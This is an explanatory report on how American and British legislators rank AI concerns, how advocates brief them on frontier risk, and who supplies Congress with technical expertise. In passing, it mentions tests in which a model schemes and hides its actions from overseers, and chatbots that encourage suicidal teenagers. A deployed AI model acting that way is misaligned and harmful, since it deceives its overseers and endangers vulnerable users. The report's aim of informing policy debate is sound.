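The most recent properly drawn sample of American politicians is three years old and covers only local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, cities and townships. CivicPulse, a nonprofit, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023. Local officials have almost no say over frontier AI, and the results are best read as a historical baseline, but few researchers have asked politicians the same questions before and after the public noticed AI.

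Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent in that year. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative grew from 35 to 55 per cent. Across both years, 83 per cent expected more surveillance, 69 per cent more misinformation and 48 per cent fewer local jobs. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy, which 80 per cent favoured, followed by retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation, at 76 per cent. Just over half did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

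Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 possible effects, and AI acting outside human control wasn't one of them. The closest was a higher chance of war between great powers, which 56 per cent expected. The low profile of loss of control in the results therefore reflects the choice of questions as much as the officials' priorities. The survey is more useful for comparing the parties. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about what government should do, which fits the contrast between the two studies of Congress.

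State legislatures and governors have also set up committees to study AI, and these committees chose which concerns to write down rather than responding to a pollster's list. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found 31 states with such a committee and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They work in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. They compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks taken from 65 research documents, and counted a risk as present if a report mentioned it at all.

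| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
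| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

On fraud, jobs and discrimination the two columns nearly match. On AI with goals of its own they could hardly differ more. (The text of the paper gives 13 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons instead of 16, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13 per cent, so the table is probably right.)

The comparison exaggerates the gap, though. The repository draws on documents written to classify AI risks, and a thorough classification will include remote ones. State committees usually had a narrower job. Ten of the 18 reports were meant to improve government services with AI, and 11 to help the state's economy. A committee considering whether a chatbot should answer questions about driving licences has little reason to discuss systems that resist human control. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge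 this difference in purpose. The reports that carry a date also run from 2020 to 2025, so the committees that wrote them could not have considered the AI incidents of 2026.

Zero out of 18 is still striking, because several committees had a broad remit and some of the reports ran to 100 pages. The committees also covered benefits more fully than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report covered each of them in nine sectors. For government services, benefits earned 83 per cent of the maximum score and risks 58 per cent. For agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk.

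### The order of concerns

Nobody has asked a good sample of legislators to rank their worries about AI, so any ranking has to be inferred. In Congress, competition with China seems to come first. The LessWrong post found that most members who talk about AI have China in mind, and that the most conservative members are more likely to talk only about China. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was describing AI as a race with China as early as 2016, according to ArcaMax. The idea has supporters in both parties. In an earlier edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 43 per cent of staffers in each party expected a law on competition with China that year, while 13 per cent of the whole sample expected one on AI regulation.

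Jobs and children come next, though it is hard to say in which order. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), three-quarters of 85 senior staffers worried that layoffs at large companies would spread, including 95 per cent of the Democrats and 56 per cent of the Republicans. The question didn't mention AI, so it shows only how receptive these offices would be to a warning about AI and work. Congress has already acted on concerns about children through the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

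Energy matters to both parties for different reasons. Senator Alan Armstrong, a Republican, told Mathur that his side was thinking about how to build power plants and data centres, and complained that some Democrats were more interested in utility bills and the climate. Fraud is prominent in the state reports, but members of Congress mention it less. The question of whether Washington or the states should regulate arises in all of these subjects. When the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose the preemption of state AI laws, it cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and teenage suicides.

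Legislators tend to sort problems by who gets hurt, while researchers who work on frontier risk first ask whether a model deceives its users, whether it follows instructions under pressure and whether people can stop it. The same event can therefore concern both groups for different reasons. When a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, legislators see a child-safety problem, and researchers see a model that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend and couldn't prevent. The two groups are closer in such cases than these descriptions suggest, but much further apart on harms that have no victims yet.

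### Whether the order is a fault

The main argument against the legislators' order of priorities rests on those future harms. Congress mostly reacts to complaints, and people rarely write in about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. An office under that pressure will deal with the complaints it has received. This works reasonably well when a problem starts small and complaints arrive early, but badly when the first clear instance might also be a disaster.

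The people who contact Congress don't represent the whole electorate either, so some of what looks like public opinion may be only the opinion of those who took part. In testimony to the same committee, Neblo (2025) reported that 22 per cent of adults say they contacted their member of Congress in the past year, and put the true figure at about one in seven. Better-educated people are more likely to get involved. State committees also heard from a narrow group. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, 19 of the 35 outside participants in New Jersey's committee came from industry and three from civic groups.

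Defenders of this order of priorities can reply that it matches what most voters care about. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, cited by ArcaMax, found that 80 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI and 70 per cent expected it to reduce job opportunities. Constituents can see lost work, higher electricity bills and chatbots that harm children, and legislatures have familiar ways to deal with these problems. Loss of control is disputed among experts, who are also unelected. On this view, legislators would be failing at their job if they put a disputed forecast ahead of constituents who had been laid off.

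Both camps also claim that voters support their preferred laws. *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) comes from TechNet, an association of technology executives. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) found that voters of both parties opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The same person could easily give both answers, since someone who prefers a single national policy may still want states to be able to pass laws until there is one. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reports that 81 per cent of voters in states with competitive Senate races want guardrails and 6 per cent want no regulation, though few people would reject guardrails if the alternative were no regulation at all.

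The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran a more careful survey in 2025, giving 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on each side before asking for their views. Majorities in both parties favoured regulating AI, and one proposal had the support of 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. This is decent evidence that voters would accept such rules, but it doesn't show how much they want them. Voters, too, can hold a belief without making it a priority, and they don't have to give anything up to support a proposal in a survey.

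The defence that legislators are representing their voters is therefore convincing on jobs and children, where legislators and the public seem to worry about the same things. It is less convincing on China. A RAND survey in spring 2025, also cited by ArcaMax, found that 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". TechNet found that 70 per cent were concerned that China could win the AI race, but people can worry about a rival without thinking the race matters more than anything else about AI. The members who treat it that way seem to be using their own judgement rather than following their voters. They are entitled to, since a representative may act on knowledge her constituents lack. But a member who does this on China can't then justify her lack of interest in loss of control by saying that no one in the district has asked about it. She would have to argue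 that the danger is less likely, or that Congress can do less about it.

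## How frontier AI risk is explained to a legislator's office

Constituents seldom write to Congress about losing control of AI, so aides who hear about it at work usually hear it from someone who asked for a meeting. Three advocates have published detailed accounts of such meetings. Orpheus met congressional staff in mid-2023 while at the Center for AI Safety. Leticia García Martínez leads the British parliamentary work of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety laws from 2023 until its money ran out in 2025. None of them is neutral, and Green-Lowe wrote his account to raise donations. But their accounts agree on enough practical detail to show how a briefing usually goes.

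### Getting the meeting

Orpheus had done little policy work before he sent a short mass email to congressional aides who handle technology. He told them where he worked and that he was preparing a response to a Commerce Department agency's request for comments on AI accountability. Many replied. Orpheus and hath record that he doubted any other subject would have got him so many meetings at the time. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors, in the member's office or by video call. Aides introduced him to two members of Congress.

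One reader objected that the account never mentions committees and that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit. Orpheus agreed that committees matter a great deal. His meetings are therefore better evidence of how a member's own staff respond to the subject than of how the people who draft most AI bills do.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez says she started with British politicians known to be interested in AI, which was slow. Cold emails to everyone else worked better than she expected. She kept writing to people who hadn't answered, and some thanked her for it. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague she should see next.

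Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), covers 140 first briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to politicians and 14 to aides alone. British MPs have three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Politicians often come to meetings on AI themselves because they have no aide to send. In Washington, ControlAI has had to rely more on staff. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over about nine months, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author.

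### What the visitor explains

Orpheus began by asking whether the aide had any questions. Usually the aide wanted him to start, so he introduced his organisation, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused. After his employer published its one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, he cited that too. He included loss of control in a longer list of threats and rarely made it his main point.

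García Martínez offers a step-by-step 45-minute briefing. She too starts from the 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A listener will ask an advocate for proof if she announces that AI could kill everyone, but is more likely to ask why these people are worried if she shows that they have called the risk a global priority.

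She explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, while a modern AI system learns from large amounts of data, and its developers can't tell by inspecting it how it will behave. She shortens this to "AI is grown, not built", because politicians who support a campaign have to explain why to other people. She then describes tests such as Apollo Research's experiments on scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from its overseers. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that these products are safe before anyone uses them. She usually brings recent newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep, and opinion polls showing that voters want regulation.

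Some listeners reply that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez points out that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees of AI companies risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. This answers the doubt about motive well, but sincere experts can still be wrong. The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear but have no equally settled test of whether people will keep control of an AI system. An aide could accept that developers should prove their systems safe and still not know what proof a law should demand.

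### What the office asks

Many of the questions from legislators' offices are basic. Aides asked Orpheus what a large language model is, how many companies build frontier AI, and how the country could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. They also asked about deepfakes. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. One aide told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A politician assumed that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026) still describes a wide gap between what politicians and their staff know about AI and what they need to know to regulate it well.

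Other questions are about politics. Green-Lowe says congressional offices often asked what some other group thought of his proposal, because most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing. They also asked which part of the public his organisation represented. He concluded that he needed a community organiser as much as a technical expert. In Britain, a politician stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, she has brought up possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

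Congressional aides most wanted draft legislation as a next step. Many asked Orpheus whether he had any for the licensing system he was proposing, and he didn't. Licensing requires many decisions, including which models need a licence, which agency grants it, what a developer must show and what happens to a developer that goes ahead without one. An aide with one free afternoon can't make those decisions, but she can show her legislative director two pages of bill text and ask whether anyone would co-sponsor it. Orpheus thought afterwards that aides take a visitor more seriously if he brings a draft.

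His written material was also too long. The response to the Commerce Department ran to more than 20 pages, and he started carrying a one-page summary only halfway through the trip. A Senate committee aide, who had no campaign to promote, described to the Washington Examiner using ChatGPT to summarise agency reports of 40 or 50 pages and opening the full report only if something stood out. An aide who reads this way may miss the caveats deep in a researcher's report.

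The Center for AI Policy published a model bill in April 2024 and, a year later, a second version meant to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to hire private auditors, and would let a small federal office block a release if the audit was inadequate. It also covered legal liability, large purchases of AI chips and emergency powers. Green-Lowe contrasted it with two Senate proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had issued a one-page framework in September 2023 but had not followed it with a bill as of May 2025. Mitt Romney and three colleagues had turned a two-page framework into a bill, but it covered only misuse connected with weapons of mass destruction.

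The Center's draft made little progress. By Green-Lowe's own account, Congress was not seriously discussing such binding requirements in May 2025. He had more success with other people's bills. Three offices accepted edits that he says would have improved safety, for example by protecting the financial independence of safety officials, but none of those bills passed. He doesn't name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

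The shortage of text has since eased. Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 states in 2026, and mentions a draft federal framework for frontier models that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The state total covers all AI bills, so it doesn't show how many offices now have usable text on catastrophic risk.

### From a briefing to a signature

Orpheus sent his finished response to everyone he had met and wrote personally to the most interested. A minority sent further questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work with him on proposals, and he thought most of the trip's value came from them. He counted about four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance. He and García Martínez both warn that people in these jobs are polite to visitors regardless of their real opinion, so only actions count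 as evidence of interest.

ControlAI therefore asks politicians to sign a public statement. Signatories cite the 2023 warning about extinction, agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and urge Britain to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before meeting ControlAI went on to sign.

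The assessment is not independent, as its authors make clear. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and was able to comment on a draft. The statement is public, so the number of signatures is easy to check, but the 48.5 per cent figure depends on ControlAI's own record of whom it met and what those people thought beforehand.

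Even if the record is complete and accurate, the share who signed doesn't measure how persuasive the briefing is, because it leaves out politicians who ignored the emails. Those who gave 45 minutes were probably more open to the subject than the rest. This selection may also have grown stronger over time. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. If both figures were counted in roughly the same way, about 60 per cent of the politicians briefed after that date must have signed to raise the overall share to nearly half. The briefing may have improved, but she also reports that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing her to colleagues, and politicians who come on a colleague's recommendation are already partly persuaded.

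Many people also signed without a briefing or before it began. At a rate of 48.5 per cent, roughly 160 meetings would give about 78 signatures, which leaves about 47 to explain. Emails from the public produced five to ten of these, by lgonza's estimate. The other signatories may have followed a colleague's example or answered an email from ControlAI.

Signing commits a politician to fairly little. The statement names no bill, calls for something the government had already promised, and attributes the warning about extinction to other people. lgonza and the co-author consider the request demanding, yet they describe signing a parliamentary motion, which other campaigns asked for, as little more than adding one's name to a list. The early signatories did take some risk of looking foolish. The aides and MPs to whom ControlAI first showed the text predicted that nobody would sign a statement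 containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, and this is the campaign's most informative result because it shows that people inside Parliament misjudged what their colleagues would say in public.

The campaign's signatures are also still far from producing a law. The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords and, in March 2026, to an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. About twelve MPs backed it, and the Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared in May. Ministers decide which bills the government brings forward, but most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers. lgonza found a record of only about one ministerial meeting with the group.

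The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited politicians unusually fast for a group with about three people working on Parliament. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. The Big Ask had the signatures of 412 MPs, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their representatives. On that precedent, ControlAI's 125 signatures are a promising start, but it would need many more, and far more public pressure, before a government felt obliged to act.

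### How many minutes an aide has

Green-Lowe estimated how much time a legislator's aide has for a single AI proposal. He imagined an aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If technology is one of those areas and contains 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If people are promoting 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour, and interruptions cut that to 20 or 30 minutes of real attention.

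People have since repeated Green-Lowe's figure of 20 to 30 minutes as the time an average aide has for AI in a whole year. His arithmetic gives 25 hours a year for AI, and 20 to 30 minutes for a single proposal. Both figures are guesses by one advocate, who didn't survey aides or look at their diaries. He also divided the time equally at every step, which no office does. An aide whose boss is sponsoring an AI bill may spend weeks on it, while another spends no time on AI at all.

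His own figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate. He reports half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people in Congress responsible for AI policy, which would take two hours of each aide's year for one organisation. But the Center held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, or about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members, so only a small group of offices can have had quarterly meetings.

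### Research, advocacy and money

Green-Lowe concluded more broadly that people worried about AI had paid for too much research and too little persuasion. Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs, and including them lowers the ratio to about 3.1. He did not publish the list, and he sorted some people by a quick reading of their biographies, so the ratio is approximate.

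He argued that policy research helps only if someone turns it into a draft, someone else takes the draft to an office, and a politician then acts on it. He compared researchers to land surveyors, one of whom can make a thousand builders more productive, while five are of little use to a single carpenter. With so few advocates, he thought, good ideas would go unread while companies kept building more dangerous systems. He said some aides he met, including some on the judiciary committees, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers' employees.

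One reply from people who work on AI governance was that advocates had little to ask for until researchers had worked out some policies. A researcher recalled someone who was gaining influence in government but left because the field had no specific requests to make of federal officials. Aides' requests for draft bills can support either side, because they show that offices want something more usable than academic papers, but also that someone has to settle the details before the advocate arrives.

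Others worried that clumsy advocacy does lasting damage, by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or by getting a bad rule written into law. Before Orpheus went to Washington, he consulted 10 to 20 people in the field. Most thought the idea important but confusing, several encouraged him, and one prominent figure told him not to go. García Martínez agrees with Green-Lowe that advocacy urgently needs more money, but she puts less weight on the ratio and sees research as a necessary first step.

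The Center for AI Policy's loss of funding is weak evidence for his case, because it could reflect either a bias against advocacy or an ordinary judgement about one troubled organisation. Its funding fell by more than half in 2025. It has laid off most of its staff and uses a small reserve to review federal bills confidentially. Funders who turned it down told Green-Lowe that they had better uses for the money, that politics no longer seemed effective, or that other people had spoken poorly of the Center. A former employee later accepted that it had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction, but still argued that funders set too high a bar for advocacy.

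### How plainly to state the danger

Advocates disagree about whether to tell an office outright that AI could cause human extinction or to begin with harms the office already worries about. García Martínez argues for being direct, because politicians talk to each other and will stop trusting an advocate who changes the message to suit each listener. Green-Lowe argues that a group that passes itself off as an ordinary think tank gives officials no reason to call it when an AI emergency comes. Orpheus says Washington's AI safety community discouraged him from being direct, although he concedes that some of its members would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

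The British signatures are the best evidence that it is possible to speak plainly about AI risk. Orpheus also met less ridicule than he expected. Many aides readily accepted that AI could threaten global security, and some said, unprompted, that they worried about systems like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But many aides were content to leave the work to someone else.

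Green-Lowe reports that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing mandatory security audits brought invitations to return and meet more senior staff. His Center also held panels on AI and music or AI and education, partly to meet aides who would not have come to an event about catastrophe. García Martínez says sexualised deepfakes led some politicians to ask whether existing law was adequate and to learn more. Friendly meetings didn't always influence what Congress wrote. Green-Lowe found that Congress's two main reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in footnotes that dismissed existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

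Much of this disagreement mixes up how to describe the danger with what remedy to request. Green-Lowe got blank stares when he discussed a ban, but his organisation was open about catastrophic risk and still got its meetings. ControlAI's statement combines an alarming description with a mild request, and the group began calling for prohibition only as its supporters learned about the subject. Some MPs called for a ban in debates in December 2025, but a backbencher can do that without writing or passing one. These accounts suggest that offices will listen to a frank description of the danger and are more easily put off by a remedy they can't imagine passing.

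The evidence for that reading comes almost entirely from advocates, each of whom reports that their own approach worked. None of them tried different pitches on similar offices and compared the results. Green-Lowe himself notes that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide.

Soon after the 2023 meetings, Orpheus thought he should have said more about loss of control. By the time of a later review, Washington accepted that AI mattered for national security, so he advised advocates to spend their time on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and to bring draft text or a specific request for a specific agency. He still recommended arguing from American interests, since officials will judge any proposal on that basis.

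He worried that Washington already has a standard response to a dangerous new technology, which is to develop it before an adversary does. That response makes sense if the danger is what China or a terrorist might do with AI. It makes much less sense if developers can't control what they build, because the country that builds it first also faces the risk first. An aide who has heard only about misuse could reasonably conclude that the United States should speed up.

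## Who supplies government with technical expertise, and who pays

Congressional aides who hear an advocate describe loss of control over AI may want a second opinion from someone with nothing to promote. Until 1995, their committees could ask the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress set up in 1972 to study new technologies. Since then, Congress has relied more on experts paid by others, including company lobbyists, think-tank analysts and fellows whose salaries come from philanthropies.

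### The office Congress closed

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced some 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer. They ranged from quick answers to studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The heads of congressional committees requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve them. The requesting committee received the full text, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

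OTA also convened panels of outside experts with different backgrounds to advise on its reports. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, told the Brennan Center that the panels had to help produce an impartial assessment, whatever interests their members came from. During the debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and used their modelling expertise to help two committees understand what different provisions would do. Lobbyists could also have supplied models, but they would have been working for clients who favoured particular provisions.

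Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who once sat on OTA's board, said that one of its studies saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, and that others helped save $60 billion on a synthetic fuels programme. The second figure assumes that Congress would have kept spending on synthetic fuels without OTA's advice, which nobody can know. But OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, so the saving on computers alone would have paid for more than 16 years at that rate.

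Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's new Republican majority in the House was pushing for smaller government. Congress also cut its other advisers. Between 1994 and 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35 per cent of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 per cent. The research service also stopped lending its specialists to committees.

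GAO took on some of OTA's work and in 2019 created a dedicated technology team, which grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023. Between 2019 and 2022 the team published 46 technology assessments and short explainers. It does most of its work at the request of Congress and consults panels of outside experts for most assessments. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The team is larger than OTA was, which the Brennan Center describes as an agency of roughly 100 specialists, so size can't be the problem. A more likely weakness is that the team is one part of a large audit agency, whereas OTA had a board of legislators from both parties who had some stake in its reports.

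In a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, 81 per cent of senior aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with the access they had. The rest presumably included people who were fairly satisfied, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of offices felt badly served. The survey is also older than GAO's technology team. The foundation's 2024 survey drew too few replies to detect anything but a large change.

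Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors on the border, which the Brennan Center gives as an example of what can go wrong. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on assurances from the contractor, Boeing, that the technology was proven. The government cancelled the programme in 2011. An office like OTA might not have caught the problem, but it would have had no financial interest in keeping the programme going.

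### Experts whom somebody else pays

Companies are the easiest source of technical advice for an aide to find. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them, according to disclosures cited by Transformer. The total is slightly more than OTA's final annual budget, about $45 million in today's money. Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects, so they spent less than this on AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, points out that Nvidia has plenty of people who understand chips but also earns money from the sales that chip rules would restrict.

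Election spending is larger still. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), investors and executives, including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had put $50 million into a political committee called Leading the Future. The committee planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections, backing candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. Public First, a rival committee that favours stricter oversight, aimed to raise $50 million, and Anthropic had pledged it $20 million. This money doesn't buy technical advice, but an aide who hears from a company may also know which candidates its executives are paying to elect.

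Some outside groups pay for congressional staff to travel. The host chooses the guests and the programme, but House rules require the host to explain its choice of guests, the ethics committee to approve the trip in advance, and the aide to disclose it afterwards. One host wrote that it had invited staff of the committees responsible for science and technology, and of members who had shown an interest in innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Visitors to a company will mostly hear from its employees, though an independent host can also arrange for critics to speak.

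Universities offer courses, such as the annual boot camp for congressional staff at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A few days of teaching can give an aide the basics, but she will still need someone to tell her whether the definition in next week's amendment makes sense. The Foundation for American Innovation also trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right.

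Other fellowships pay a specialist to work full time in an office for a year or more. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after six years as a House aide, during which he struggled to find experts on technology questions. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that the programme has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. One of them, Victoria Houed, hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the Speaker's office, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She had assumed that the loudest people on social media held the power, but found that seniority and committee seats mattered more than good ideas.

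TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026 and their subjects. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine of the descriptions mention AI, alongside subjects such as energy, jobs, national security and surveillance. None mentions catastrophic risk, though a heading such as "AI governance" could include it. The fellow in Representative Lori Trahan's office works on consumer protection and privacy, even though Trahan co-wrote the draft federal framework for frontier models.

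The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and also places fellows in executive agencies and think tanks. It selects fellows and trains them part time for about ten weeks. They then approach possible hosts, and both fellow and host must agree to the placement. Horizon pays the fellow's salary, and the host directs the work.

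Horizon pays its fellows well by congressional standards. For 2027 it offers base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a Horizon fellow in a House office will earn at least $130,000, more than the median legislative director, who may be their supervisor. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said at the time that too high a salary would attract people unwilling to live on government pay afterwards.

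| Source of expertise | Who pays | Who chooses the expert | Who decides what the expert works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team | Congress | GAO | Mostly Congress, through requests |
| Company lobbyist or briefing | The company | The company | The company |
| Sponsored trip | The host | The host | The host |
| University course | Usually the university or its donors | The university | The university |
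| TechCongress or Horizon fellow | The programme and its donors | The programme, then the office | The office |

Formally, a fellow answers to the office almost as fully as an employee does. The dispute over Horizon was about whether a donor could still influence the office by funding the fellow.

### The Horizon dispute

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism and had long worried that future AI systems might threaten human survival. Three senators leading on AI legislation with majority leader Chuck Schumer each had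 a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the critics, feared that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress might turn its attention to AI only once, so choosing the wrong subject would be a serious mistake.

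The second complaint was about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its officials sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Raji argued that a licensing system would strengthen the companies already in the lead, because only a few could cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

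Zwetsloot replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and didn't steer them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller competitors. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. The Senate offices that answered said that senators made their own decisions, and that the fellows worked under senior staff or had little to do with AI bills.

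Politico found one document that weakens the claim about screening. In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy page on the fellowship said it would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The page also welcomed ideological diversity and said candidates didn't need any particular worldview, so this was not a test of belief, though it could have affected who applied.

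Stretton's claim that the AI industry had inserted the fellows into Congress as staff goes further than the evidence. The money came from a philanthropist with a stake in one AI company, and licensing might have helped or hurt that company. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. Skaggs's request for disclosure is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Zwetsloot wouldn't tell Politico how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

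Horizon's answers also don't address how a donor can shape the advice Congress receives without instructing anyone, by deciding which subjects get free experts. An office that wants help with AI or biosecurity can take a fellow at no cost to its budget, while one that wants an expert on rural housing may have to pay for one. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). That rule guards against instructions from donors, but it doesn't affect their choice of subjects.

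### After the investigation

The programme survived and grew. By 2026 Horizon advertised a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, and it had added the senior fellowships and a faster scheme that sends experienced people to executive agencies. Horizon says more than 90 per cent of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy and government. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, Founders Pledge reported that all the fellows its staff interviewed said the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service, but it considered it too early to judge the effect on careers. Applicants are already interested in government, and some would have gone there anyway.

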